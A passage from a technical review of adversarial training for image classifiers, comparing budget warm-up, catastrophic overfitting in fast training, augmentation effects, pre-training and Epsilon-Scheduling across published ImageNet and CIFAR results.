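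Liu and colleagues trained those models from random weights at a constant 0.4, which is also a reason to doubt that 0.35 is a fixed limit. They used a learning rate of 0.0001, while the lowest Shaeiri and colleagues list is 0.001. This difference could explain the different outcomes, although the networks and training attacks differed too.

Shaeiri and colleagues suggested that training fails because of the shape of the loss. They computed the loss along the straight line from a network's starting weights to its final weights. It formed a simple valley at small perturbation budgets but not at large ones. When they started from a network already trained at a budget of 0.3, the loss along the line was again close to a simple valley. This explanation is still a conjecture, because one line through a space with so many dimensions is little evidence about the other paths gradient descent could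 take.

They also remarked, without giving figures, that starting from ordinarily trained weights did not make large perturbation budgets learnable, and that the starting model had to be robust already. But their ordinary models were trained on small datasets, so the remark is weak evidence about networks pre-trained on millions of photographs.

Training with a small perturbation budget and then a larger one also works on ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained models that were already robust at 4/255 for 25 more epochs at 8/255. A large ConvNeXt reached 71.7% clean and 33.2% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best earlier model, a transformer trained from scratch at 8/255, reached 69.2% and 28.7%. Because the architectures differ, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the starting weights. The earlier model also shows that training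 from scratch at 8/255 is possible on ImageNet.

### Raising the budget during training

Budget warm-up avoids the need for a separate first model. Training begins with a budget of zero or close to it and raises the budget as the network improves. In the linear schedule of Liu and colleagues, the budget at epoch d is

$$\varepsilon(d) = \min\left(\varepsilon_{\text{target}},\; \varepsilon_{\max}\,\frac{d}{D}\right)$$

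where D is the length of the schedule in epochs. For CIFAR-10 they set the target to 8/255 and ε_max to 16/255, so the budget reached its target halfway through and then stayed there.

On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.4, raising the budget gradually gave good results over a wider range of learning rates than keeping it constant, and it allowed the narrow networks to train. Raising the learning rate gradually while keeping the budget constant was less reliable, and some runs failed to converge.

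Liu and colleagues also tested a periodic schedule, which restarts the learning rate and the budget warm-up. They saved a model at the end of each of three periods and combined the models' predictions. The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured at 8/255 under Auto-PGD using the cross-entropy loss.

| Budget schedule | Models combined | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
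|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 81.4% | 42.7% |
| Linear warm-up | 1 | 81.5% | 44.3% |
| Constant | 3 | 79.0% | 49.7% |
| Linear warm-up, restarted each period | 3 | 79.7% | 50.3% |

For a single model, warm-up added 1.6 points of robust accuracy. Most of the periodic schedule's gain came from restarting the learning rate and combining three models, which added seven points even with a constant budget. Using three models also triples the computation needed for each prediction.

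Warm-up does not always work. Shaeiri and colleagues raised the budget by 0.01 per epoch on MNIST and reached 91% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. On CIFAR-10, they tried several schedules for larger budgets, but the models either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted.

The benefit of warm-up also varies among transformers. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, a very small transformer trained poorly in its first epochs on 100 ImageNet classes. A 20-epoch warm-up to 4/255 raised its clean accuracy from 48.46% to 56.10% and its robust accuracy under Auto-PGD from 30.48% to 34.88%. For a larger transformer on all 1,000 classes, a ten-epoch warm-up added only 0.30 points to clean accuracy and 0.66 points to robust accuracy. In 2025, Ngnawé and colleagues adapted warm-up to fine-tuning pre-trained models and called it Epsilon-Scheduling.

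### Sudden failure with single-step attacks

Large experiments often save time by training with a one-step attack, which can cause catastrophic overfitting. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, gave the failure this name and showed how small changes to the attack can cause or prevent it. They trained a variant of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and tested it with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points:

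| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random point | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random point | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

In the failed runs, robust accuracy fell suddenly to zero, even on the training images. Both failed models did well on unaltered images, so clean accuracy did not reveal the failure. An engineer can detect it by regularly running PGD on a small batch of training images. When Wong and colleagues stopped the first run on detecting the failure, they saved a model with 71.14% clean and 38.86% robust accuracy.

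A one-step attack such as FGSM works only if the loss keeps rising to the edge of the budget. The network can learn to classify images at the edge correctly while still failing on images between the original and the edge. Wong and colleagues noted that a step of eight levels from the original image changes each colour value by eight levels or not at all. If the attack starts from a random point within the budget and takes a step of ten levels, a value that begins four levels below the original can end six levels above it. A step of 16 levels from a random start always reaches the edge, and training fails again. They conjectured that the training images must cover the whole range of permitted changes.

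*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this explanation, and its experiments suggest that variety in the attacked images is not essential. A random start makes the total change to each image smaller on average, and the loss is closer to linear over shorter distances. This would also explain why a random start does not prevent the failure at larger perturbation budgets.

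Even at moderate budgets, a random start may only postpone the failure. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the failure on CIFAR-10 from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports an experiment that used no random starts but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever catastrophic overfitting began. The network lost and regained its robustness several times but ended up robust. One-step training with random starts failed after about 15,000 batches. The ability to recover from catastrophic overfitting may therefore matter more than the random start.

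Later fixes include GradAlign, which trains the network to have similar loss gradients at the clean and the attacked image. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several such methods and concludes that they do not adequately explain the mechanism behind the failure. The cause is still disputed, although the failure is easy to reproduce and measure.

### Heavy augmentation

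Training can also fail at an ordinary perturbation budget if augmentation makes the images hard to classify even before the attack. Vision transformers trained only on ImageNet usually need heavy augmentation to avoid overfitting. RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions, such as rotations and colour changes. MixUp blends two images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion.

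Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, combined all three with one-step adversarial training at 4/255. Their DeiT-S, a transformer with about 22 million weights, reached only about 4% robust accuracy under five-step PGD. They attributed this to over-regularisation, meaning that the augmentation and the attack together made the images too hard to learn from. When they gradually increased the augmentation strength over the first ten epochs, robust accuracy rose to about 44%.

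The success of this schedule supports their explanation but does not prove it. They trained with a one-step attack, so the 4% could also reflect catastrophic overfitting, which cannot be distinguished from underfitting by robust accuracy alone. Removing the heavy augmentation and using the optimiser common for convolutional networks also stabilised training, but the resulting model had lower clean accuracy than the one trained with the gradual schedule (59.9% versus 66.5%) and lower robust accuracy under 100-step PGD (31.9% versus 40.3%). Heavy augmentation also made training unstable for a ResNet-50, and sometimes made it fail completely, so the problem is not confined to transformers.

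The collapse may depend on small details of the set-up. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, a DeiT-S trained with heavy augmentation from the start reached 66.30% clean accuracy and 32.70% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper suggests that this run succeeded because the learning rate rose over ten epochs, compared with five in the failed run, but no experiment in it isolates that change.

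In the same study, ConvNeXt-T failed with and without budget warm-up. Its clean and robust accuracy were both 0.08%, about what guessing would give with 1,000 classes. This fits either divergence, which is how Singh and colleagues describe it, or a constant classifier. It rules out catastrophic overfitting, which leaves clean accuracy high. Heavy augmentation alone did not cause the failure, because the same network reached 79.87% clean accuracy when trained with heavy augmentation but no attacks.

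ConvNeXt-T reached 71.64% clean and 44.44% robust accuracy with light augmentation, budget warm-up and ten times the weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero). Warm-up had not prevented the failure under heavy augmentation, so the lighter augmentation or the stronger weight decay must have made the difference. However, PoolFormer-M12, another model in the study, collapsed with strong weight decay even under light augmentation.

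Heavy augmentation can also harm a network without stopping it from learning. The study changed one setting at a time for XCiT-S12, a transformer with 26 million weights, on ImageNet at 4/255:

| Training recipe | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy augmentation | 71.68% | 28.70% |
| Budget warm-up added | 71.98% | 29.36% |
| Augmentation made light | 71.70% | 38.78% |
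| Weight decay increased | 72.34% | 41.78% |

Lighter augmentation brought the largest gain, more than nine points of robust accuracy, and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. The paper conjectures that learning to resist attacks already uses much of a network's capacity, and that heavily altered images use more of it without improving performance on new images enough to compensate.

The study also measured how close a one-step attack came to the loss reached by a 200-step attack. On XCiT-S12, the one-step attack fell much further short with heavy augmentation than with the light recipe. The network was therefore training against weaker attacks, which could explain some of its lower robust accuracy. But the two recipes also differed in weight decay, so the comparison does not show that augmentation alone weakened the attacks.

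Training from scratch under strong perturbations or augmentation may work better with larger networks and slower training. Singh and colleagues cite a ViT-B, with about four times as many weights as DeiT-S, that another group trained with heavy augmentation for 300 epochs. It reached 53.5% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255. This result fits the capacity conjecture and the learning-rate explanation equally well, because the longer schedule also allowed the learning rate to rise more slowly.

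Singh and colleagues instead changed the starting weights. With heavy augmentation, their ConvNeXt failed to train from random weights but trained successfully from a standard model pre-trained on ImageNet. They suggest that a low loss on clean images helps the network through the first stages of adversarial training. This explanation fits the slow early progress that Liu and colleagues measured from random weights, but Singh and colleagues did not test it separately. Their perturbation budget was only 4/255, so their result does not contradict the remark by Shaeiri and colleagues that weights from standard training did not help at much larger budgets.

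## Does starting from an ordinary pre-trained model raise both accuracy and robustness?

Starting from an ordinary pre-trained model raises both accuracy and robustness, often by five points or more each, compared with adversarial training from scratch under the same recipe. The clearest evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who took public standard models trained on ImageNet-1k and trained them adversarially on the same images. Because pre-training added no new images, any gain must come from the starting weights and the extra training that produced them.

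They adversarially trained each network for 50 epochs at 4/255 with a two-step attack and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on 5,000 images. They then changed one part of the recipe at a time, keeping each change. Their six networks included ConvNeXt-T and a version of ViT-S, a small vision transformer, with a convolutional stem. A convolutional stem processes the image with a few layers of small, overlapping filters instead of cutting it into separate patches.

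| Training recipe | ConvNeXt-T, clean | ConvNeXt-T, robust | ViT-S with stem, clean | ViT-S with stem, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights, light augmentation | 64.0% | 37.1% | 62.8% | 34.4% |
| Pre-trained weights, light augmentation | 69.4% | 41.6% | 71.2% | 44.3% |
| Pre-trained weights, heavy augmentation | 71.0% | 46.5% | 69.9% | 44.0% |
| The same for 300 epochs | 72.4% | 48.6% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

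Changing only the starting weights raised clean accuracy by 4.9 to 8.4 points and robust accuracy by 4.5 to 9.9 points in all six networks. The ViT-S with a stem gained the most.

Heavy augmentation had made ConvNeXt training fail from random weights, but it added another 4.9 points of robust accuracy to the pre-trained ConvNeXt-T. With the same augmentation, the ViT-S lost 1.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.3 points of robust accuracy. The other networks that process the whole image at a single resolution gained almost no robust accuracy after 50 epochs.

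Singh and colleagues argue that heavy augmentation makes the task harder, so these networks need longer training to benefit from it. Training for 300 epochs did raise the ViT-S's scores by 2.6 and 4.1 points. But they did no 300-epoch run with light augmentation, so the augmentation may have contributed little to that gain. They also did no 300-epoch run from random weights, so ConvNeXt-T's full rise from 37.1% to 48.6% is not the effect of pre-training alone.

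Pre-training also helped ConvNeXt-T against a type of attack not used in its training, which limits the ℓ2 norm of the changes to an image (their combined size, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares). With this limit set to 2, pre-trained weights raised robust accuracy from 28.9% to 42.4%, but adding heavy augmentation lowered it to 38.1%. Pre-training did not help a ViT-S without the stem, whose robust accuracy fell from 35.5% to 34.5%.

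### The loss compared with the ordinary model

The starting model in these experiments was already an ordinary classifier for the same 1,000 classes, so its clean accuracy before adversarial training is the second baseline. The three small ordinary models with stems had clean accuracies between 79.2% and 80.9%, and the versions without stems were 0.5 to 1.0 points more accurate. Even after 300 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning, the ViT-S with a stem was about seven or eight points below its starting accuracy, and ConvNeXt-T was seven to nine points below.

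This loss is close to the average gap of 8.5 points that Bunzel found between robust ImageNet models and ordinary models with the same architecture. Only one of the 30 robust models beat its ordinary counterpart. For some architectures, Bunzel used the ordinary model's accuracy from the original training recipe even though a later recipe gives better results, which made those baselines easier to beat.

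### Vision transformers on small datasets

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, studied tasks with far fewer images. They trained ViT-B on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 40 epochs, using ten-step PGD. When trained from random weights, the model underfitted, with robust accuracy of only about 30% even on its training images. Starting from a standard ImageNet model let it fit the training images better and raised robust accuracy on test images by about 20 points under PGD. Under AutoAttack, the average gain from pre-training was about 16 points.

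These gains are larger than those on ImageNet, but here pre-training also gave the network more than a million extra images. The baseline was also unusually weak, because the transformer learned badly from 50,000 images alone. With ordinary cropping and flipping, the pre-trained ViT-B reached 85.53% clean accuracy and 48.33% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A wide residual network trained from scratch with TRADES reached 84.92% and 53.08%, so pre-training did not make the transformer better than a good convolutional network trained without it.

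Mo and colleagues found a similar benefit on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They used the older version because the newer one's test set includes some ImageNet training images, which would have given the pre-trained models an unfair advantage.

Starting from a pre-trained model did not prevent every training failure. In the first updates, the gradients of ViT-B and DeiT-S became extremely large, and both models ended at 10% clean and robust accuracy, no better than guessing. Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than 1 to length 1 without changing its direction, solved this. With clipping, DeiT-S reached 84.13% clean and 47.26% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Swin-B, a transformer that processes the image at several resolutions, trained successfully without clipping and gained less than half a percentage point of robust accuracy from it. Clipping made almost no difference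 to convolutional networks.

Another transformer, ConViT-B, reached only 61.54% clean and 34.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with pre-trained weights and clipping. Mo and colleagues then weakened the attack during the first epochs by randomly leaving some attention blocks out of its gradient calculation and removing the perturbation from randomly chosen patches. They did both less often as training progressed. Clean accuracy rose to 85.80% and robust accuracy to 49.33%, so some pre-trained networks still need the kind of gradual start that helps training from random weights.

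Using a larger dataset for ordinary pre-training did not consistently raise robust accuracy. Mo and colleagues got slightly lower robust accuracy from ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million images, than from ImageNet-1k. In Singh and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, starting from models also pre-trained on ImageNet-21k changed robust accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.2 points and raised clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

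### Disagreements about augmentation and longer training

Mo and colleagues found that CutMix and MixUp improved the robustness of ViT-B on CIFAR-10, while RandAugment reduced it. Adding CutMix and MixUp together raised the model's robust accuracy from 48.33% to 49.06% but lowered its clean accuracy from 85.53% to 83.16%. On Imagenette, both measures rose by two to three points. Singh and colleagues always used RandAugment together with the other methods, so their results cannot show whether it hurt the transformers. They disagree with Mo and colleagues mainly about ConvNeXt, which clearly benefited from the full combination.

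The results on longer training also conflict. Mo and colleagues extended training from 40 to 80 epochs and saw no benefit for ViT-B or Swin-B, and possibly some harm. Singh and colleagues extended it from 50 to 300 epochs, and all six of their networks improved.

The size of the dataset could explain this. A network trained repeatedly on the same 50,000 lightly altered images may start to memorise them, whereas Singh and colleagues had more than a million heavily altered images. The short ImageNet runs by Mo and colleagues fit this explanation. After ten epochs, their ViT-B had 62.34% clean and 28.81% robust accuracy, compared with 73.32% and 50.02% for a ViT-B that Singh and colleagues trained for 50 epochs. The two studies also used different attacks and augmentation, so training length may account for only part of the gap.

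### Ten epochs of adversarial fine-tuning

In *A Simple Fine-tuning Is All You Need*, Jeddi, Shafiee and Wong (2020) noticed that a network's robust accuracy on test images peaks early in adversarial training and then declines, while its robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. They therefore proposed a much shorter schedule, which trains an ordinary model first and then fine-tunes it adversarially for only ten epochs. The learning rate starts low so that the network does not lose what it has learned, then rises for a few epochs and falls quickly before the network overfits.

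The table shows their results under 20-step PGD. The budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and only 2/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD training from scratch | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | Ten-epoch fine-tuning | 88.15% | 51.7% | 486 minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD training from scratch | 62% | 20.50% | about 5,000 minutes |
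| CIFAR-100 | Ten-epoch fine-tuning | 68.15% | 23.29% | 486 minutes |
| ImageNet | PGD training from scratch | 68.0% | 45.0% | about 280 hours |
| ImageNet | Ten-epoch fine-tuning | 69.5% | 43.0% | 32 hours |

Compared with training from scratch, starting from an ordinary pre-trained model raised both clean and robust accuracy on the two CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy by 1.5 points but lowered robust accuracy by two. Every fine-tuned model was less accurate on clean images than an ordinary model, by about seven points on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100.

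These gains call for caution because Jeddi and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, and the two CIFAR-10 networks had different architectures. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, warn that differences in architecture, settings and extra data can make a method look better than it is, so their benchmark of fast adversarial training methods keeps all three the same. The CIFAR-100 comparison uses one architecture, but part of its gain may come from stopping training early. Separating the effect of pre-training from that of early stopping would require training a network from random weights with an equally careful schedule.

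The reported times also leave out the ordinary pre-training, which took about 750 minutes for the CIFAR-100 network. Including it brings the total to roughly 1,240 minutes, still a quarter of the time for PGD training from scratch.

Singh and colleagues later wrote that short adversarial fine-tuning had not matched the robustness of full adversarial training, citing Jeddi and colleagues as an example. The results from Singh's group are consistent with this, since all their pre-trained networks became more robust with more epochs.

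Jeddi and colleagues also report one result in favour of larger pre-training sets. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pre-trained on about a billion weakly labelled images. It reached 74.5% clean and 50.5% robust accuracy on ImageNet, respectively 5 and 7.5 points higher than the same network with standard pre-training. This conflicts with the lack of benefit from ImageNet-21k. The short schedule may make the quality of the starting weights matter more, or the much smaller budget may preserve more of what the network had learned. No experiment has tested either explanation.

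### Do the gains survive equal compute?

The pre-trained networks in the ablation had better starting weights and more total training than those that started from random weights. A fairer test compares them with networks that had longer or better-tuned adversarial training from scratch.

Singh and colleagues estimate training compute as the number of passes through the network per training image. In each epoch, a k-step attack takes k passes and the weight update takes one more, so training for 50 epochs with a two-step attack takes 50 × 3 = 150 passes. The table lists this number for their own pre-trained models and for models that other groups trained from scratch, all on ImageNet at 4/255 and tested with AutoAttack.

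| Network | Starting weights | Adversarial passes per image | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Random | 220 | 71.6% | 44.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Pre-trained | 150 | 71.0% | 46.5% |
| ViT-S | Random | 220 | 66.8% | 37.9% |
| ViT-S | Pre-trained | 150 | 66.8% | 39.1% |
| ViT-B | Random | 900 | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| ViT-B with stem | Pre-trained | 750 | 76.3% | 54.7% |
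| ConvNeXt-B | Random | 1,200 | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem | Pre-trained | 1,000 | 75.2% | 56.3% |

Against these stronger baselines, pre-training no longer raises clean accuracy, and its advantage in robust accuracy shrinks to 0.5 to 2.1 points. Some of that may come from the stems or other differences between recipes. The large gains in the ablation therefore came partly from a weak baseline.

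The passes in the table also exclude pre-training. Mo and colleagues give 300 epochs as a typical length for ordinary transformer training on ImageNet. Ordinary training uses one pass per image in each epoch, so pre-training for that long would add 300 passes. This would bring the pre-trained ConvNeXt-T to 450 passes, about twice as many as its counterpart trained from scratch, and the larger pre-trained models would also need more passes than their counterparts. But anyone who can download the pre-trained weights can skip pre-training.

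In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 100 epochs of adversarial training with 20 epochs of ordinary training followed by 80 of adversarial training. Starting with ordinary training raised clean accuracy from 70.16% to 72.97% and cut training time by about 17%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at 36.2%.

In a second test, they varied the share of epochs that used ordinary training. Shares of 10% to 30% raised clean accuracy slightly without reducing robust accuracy, but at 50% both accuracies were more than three points lower than with adversarial training throughout. Their baseline was poor compared with the 81.4% clean accuracy that Liu, Salzmann and colleagues had reached on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 trained from random weights, so the small gain might disappear with a better training recipe.

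Attacks that need less computation could save more time. *Fast is better than free* showed that one-step training from scratch can collapse without random starts. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) used the same kind of one-step attack to fine-tune pre-trained models at 4/255 and 8/255, and reached robust accuracy close to that from PGD. Results were similar under AutoAttack on two of the datasets, one of dogs and one of flowers.

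### Adversarial pre-training on a billion images

The most robust ImageNet models come from a different use of pre-training, in which the network already meets attacks during the first stage. Wang, Li and colleagues call their version AdvXL. It has two stages:

1. A long, cheap stage on images reduced to 112 × 112 pixels, with one-step attacks.
2. A short stage on full-size images of 224 × 224 pixels, with three-step attacks.

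A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone reached 68.5% clean accuracy and 39.3% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD after a 200-epoch first stage. A 20-epoch second stage raised these to 73.0% and 52.5%. Using the same computation to extend the first stage instead gave much worse results. Three-step attacks in the first stage left the final robust accuracy unchanged and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points, so strong attacks were necessary only in the second stage.

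Wang, Li and colleagues used these savings to add images and enlarge the network. The extra images came from ImageNet-21k or from two collections of captioned web photographs, LAION-400M and DataComp-1B. For the web photographs, the network learned to match each attacked image to its caption. The compute figures below are relative to the first row.

| Network | Extra images in the first stage | Cost | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
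|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 3.4 | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k | 3.4 | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k, longer training | 6.8 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| ViT-L/16 | LAION-400M | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | DataComp-1B | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

The network processed the same total number of images in the second and third rows, so the rows differ only in the variety of those images. ImageNet-21k added 1.0 point of clean accuracy and 1.4 points of robust accuracy, whereas in ordinary pre-training it had barely improved robustness. The number of extra images may therefore matter less than whether the network is trained against attacks on them, as the research on unlabelled images also suggested.

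The largest AdvXL model, ViT-g/14, took about 12 times as much compute to train as the previous record holder and raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.6% to 71.0%. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests AdvXL models as the image encoders of language models that accept pictures.

ViT-g/14's clean accuracy of 83.9% is higher than that of the small ordinary models in the ablation by Singh and colleagues. But ViT-g/14 has a billion weights, while those models had fewer than 30 million and were trained on ImageNet-1k alone. Wang, Li and colleagues did not report results for a ViT-g/14 trained ordinarily on the same images, which would have shown how much clean accuracy the model lost in becoming robust.

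## Why does the same method sometimes fail on a new task, and can that be repaired?

Adversarial fine-tuning of a standard pre-trained model worked well on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but it barely works on some small datasets. Ngnawé and colleagues (ICLR 2026) found this with six standard models and five datasets. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, their ViT-B reached 68.1% clean accuracy on one dataset but only 6.4% on another.

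The other models were Swin-B, ConvNeXt-B, ResNet-50 and two versions of CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions. The datasets were:

- Caltech-256, with 257 kinds of object that mostly look very different
- CUB, with 200 species of birds
- Stanford Dogs, with 120 breeds
- Stanford Cars, with 196 car models
- FGVC-Aircraft, with 100 variants of aircraft

Ngnawé and colleagues updated all the weights for 50 epochs on images attacked with seven-step Auto-PGD. They measured robust accuracy with ten steps of the same attack.

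### Suboptimal transfer

Ngnawé and colleagues use the term "suboptimal transfer" for cases where adversarial fine-tuning gives substantially lower clean accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning of the same model. Even a perturbation budget of 1/255 reduced clean accuracy by up to 14%.

The term covers very different outcomes. A loss of about ten points is normal for adversarial training on ImageNet and still leaves a useful model, whereas a model that recognises 6% of aircraft is not useful.

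The outcome depended more on the dataset than on the model. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, Swin-B reached 80.0% clean accuracy on Caltech and 7.7% on Aircraft. But the order of difficulty varied by model. ViT-B did better on dogs than on birds (56.4% versus 42.8%), while Swin-B did better on birds than on dogs (72.3% versus 61.9%). Raising the budget could also cause a sudden drop. ConvNeXt-B's clean accuracy on birds fell from 76.3% at 4/255 to 5.0% at 8/255.

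### Learning starts late

In ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on validation images (images held back from training to monitor progress) rises from the first epoch. In robust fine-tuning with a fixed perturbation budget, it can stay close to the level of random guessing for much of the training. Ngnawé and colleagues defined the start of learning as the epoch in which validation accuracy passed 5%. With a budget of 4/255, learning started at about epoch 10 on Caltech, epoch 25 on Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft. Larger budgets delayed it further, and some runs never reached 5%.

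They call this delayed task adaptation. Their explanation is that training against attacks distorts useful pre-trained features before the model has adapted to the new task. The length of the delay had a correlation of above 90% with the final loss of accuracy.

This correlation does not show that the delay causes the loss. Both are measured from the same accuracy curve, so they are partly linked by construction. For example, a run that never passes 5% has the longest possible delay and must also end at or below 5% accuracy. A large budget or a difficult task could also slow the start and separately limit the accuracy the model can reach.

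Ngnawé and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, so a model that starts learning late has fewer epochs left and also learns in smaller steps. By epoch 30 of 50, the rate is only about a third of its peak. Training for longer with the same fixed perturbation budget, and keeping the learning rate high until learning begins, would help to separate these explanations. Ngnawé and colleagues list as an open question whether the delay is the only cause.

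### Epsilon-Scheduling

Their remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, starts with ordinary fine-tuning and introduces the attack gradually. If ε_g is the target budget, the budget in epoch t is

$$\varepsilon(t)=\alpha(t)\,\varepsilon_g,\qquad \alpha(t)=\begin{cases}0 & t<T_1\\[2pt] \dfrac{t-T_1}{T_2-T_1} & T_1\le t<T_2\\[2pt] 1 & t\ge T_2\end{cases}$$

The budget starts to rise at the first hinge, T₁, and reaches its target at the second, T₂. Setting both to zero gives a fixed budget. Setting only T₁ to zero gives the plain warm-up that some researchers use when training from random weights.

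For 50 epochs, Ngnawé and colleagues set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37. The rise takes 25 epochs, so each epoch adds one twenty-fifth of the target. Counting epochs from 0 to 49, the budgets are:

| Epoch | α | Budget for a target of 4/255 | Budget for a target of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.2 | 0.8/255 | 1.6/255 |
| 22 | 0.4 | 1.6/255 | 3.2/255 |
| 27 | 0.6 | 2.4/255 | 4.8/255 |
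| 32 | 0.8 | 3.2/255 | 6.4/255 |
| 37–49 | 1 | 4/255 | 8/255 |

The two hinge values come from the worst case, Swin-B on Aircraft, and are the same for every model and dataset. In that case, ordinary fine-tuning had reached 90% of its final validation accuracy by epoch 11, and with a fixed budget, learning started around epoch 37 on average.

### What the schedule improves

At 4/255, the schedule raised Swin-B's clean accuracy on all five datasets, but its robust accuracy on only two:

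| Dataset | Fixed budget, clean | Fixed budget, robust | Schedule, clean | Schedule, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 7.7% | 4.8% | 73.8% | 32.0% |
| Cars | 60.2% | 29.7% | 84.7% | 43.2% |
| CUB | 72.3% | 41.9% | 82.3% | 41.6% |
| Caltech | 80.0% | 57.2% | 85.4% | 56.4% |
| Dogs | 61.9% | 26.9% | 72.7% | 24.3% |

On Aircraft and Cars, clean and robust accuracy both rose by a wide margin. On CUB and Caltech, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy hardly changed. On Dogs, the schedule raised clean accuracy by 10.8 points but lowered robust accuracy by 2.6 points, which is the usual trade-off.

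Ngnawé and colleagues report two robust accuracies for Cars with a fixed budget, 29.7% and 31.9%. The higher figure is more plausible, because they measured 29.9% with AutoAttack, a stronger attack that should give a lower accuracy. If 31.9% is correct, the schedule's gain on Cars is 11.3 points instead of 13.5.

Six models and five datasets make 30 combinations at each budget. Clean accuracy was higher with the schedule in all 30 at both budgets. Robust accuracy was higher in 21 of 30 at 4/255 and in 27 of 30 at 8/255 (the paper's text says 28, but its table shows 27). The averages over all 30 were:

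| Budget | Fixed, clean | Fixed, robust | Schedule, clean | Schedule, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 20.6% | 76.2% | 36.0% |
| 8/255 | 19.4% | 8.2% | 69.3% | 21.7% |

The two CLIP models account for much of the gain in robust accuracy. At 4/255, the schedule raised their average from 10% to 44%, and the average of the other four models from 26% to 32%. The most extreme case was CLIP's ConvNeXt on Cars, which had 2.8% clean and 1.6% robust accuracy with a fixed budget. With the schedule it had 90.9% and 74.1%, the best result of any model on that dataset. Its pre-trained weights were therefore an excellent starting point, even though training with a fixed budget gave poor results.

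Ngnawé and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for the fixed budget and reused them for the schedule, which should favour the fixed budget if anything. The very small p-values they report for the differences overstate the certainty, because the tests treat the 30 combinations as independent although they share models and datasets. They ran AutoAttack only for Swin-B on Cars and Aircraft, where it lowered the robust accuracy of the scheduled models by about one point or less.

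### Which part of the schedule matters?

Ngnawé and colleagues varied the two hinges for Swin-B on Cars. The baseline here is the version with 31.9% robust accuracy.

| Schedule | T₁ | T₂ | Clean, 4/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 0 | 0 | 60.2% | 31.9% | 6.5% | 3.2% |
| Plain warm-up | 0 | 12 | 67.7% | 40.2% | 36.2% | 10.5% |
| Plain warm-up | 0 | 30 | 78.4% | 44.7% | 63.3% | 21.8% |
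| Plain warm-up | 0 | 50 | 82.3% | 40.3% | 75.4% | 19.9% |
| Abrupt switch | 5 | 5 | 64.2% | 29.5% | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Abrupt switch | 12 | 12 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Two hinges | 5 | 25 | 81.1% | 48.6% | 74.8% | 26.0% |
| Two hinges, standard choice | 12 | 37 | 84.7% | 43.2% | 78.0% | 23.5% |
| Two hinges | 12 | 50 | 84.8% | 35.8% | 81.1% | 16.6% |

The gradual rise in the perturbation budget matters most. At 4/255, a plain 30-epoch warm-up gave slightly higher robust accuracy than the standard schedule, though its clean accuracy was 6.3 points lower. Reaching the full budget later generally raised clean accuracy but left fewer epochs to train at that budget, and robust accuracy fell when the rise lasted until the end of training. Changing when the rise starts and ends shifts this trade-off. For example, a rise from epoch 5 to epoch 25 gave 5.4 points more robust accuracy at 4/255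 than the standard schedule, but 3.6 points less clean accuracy.

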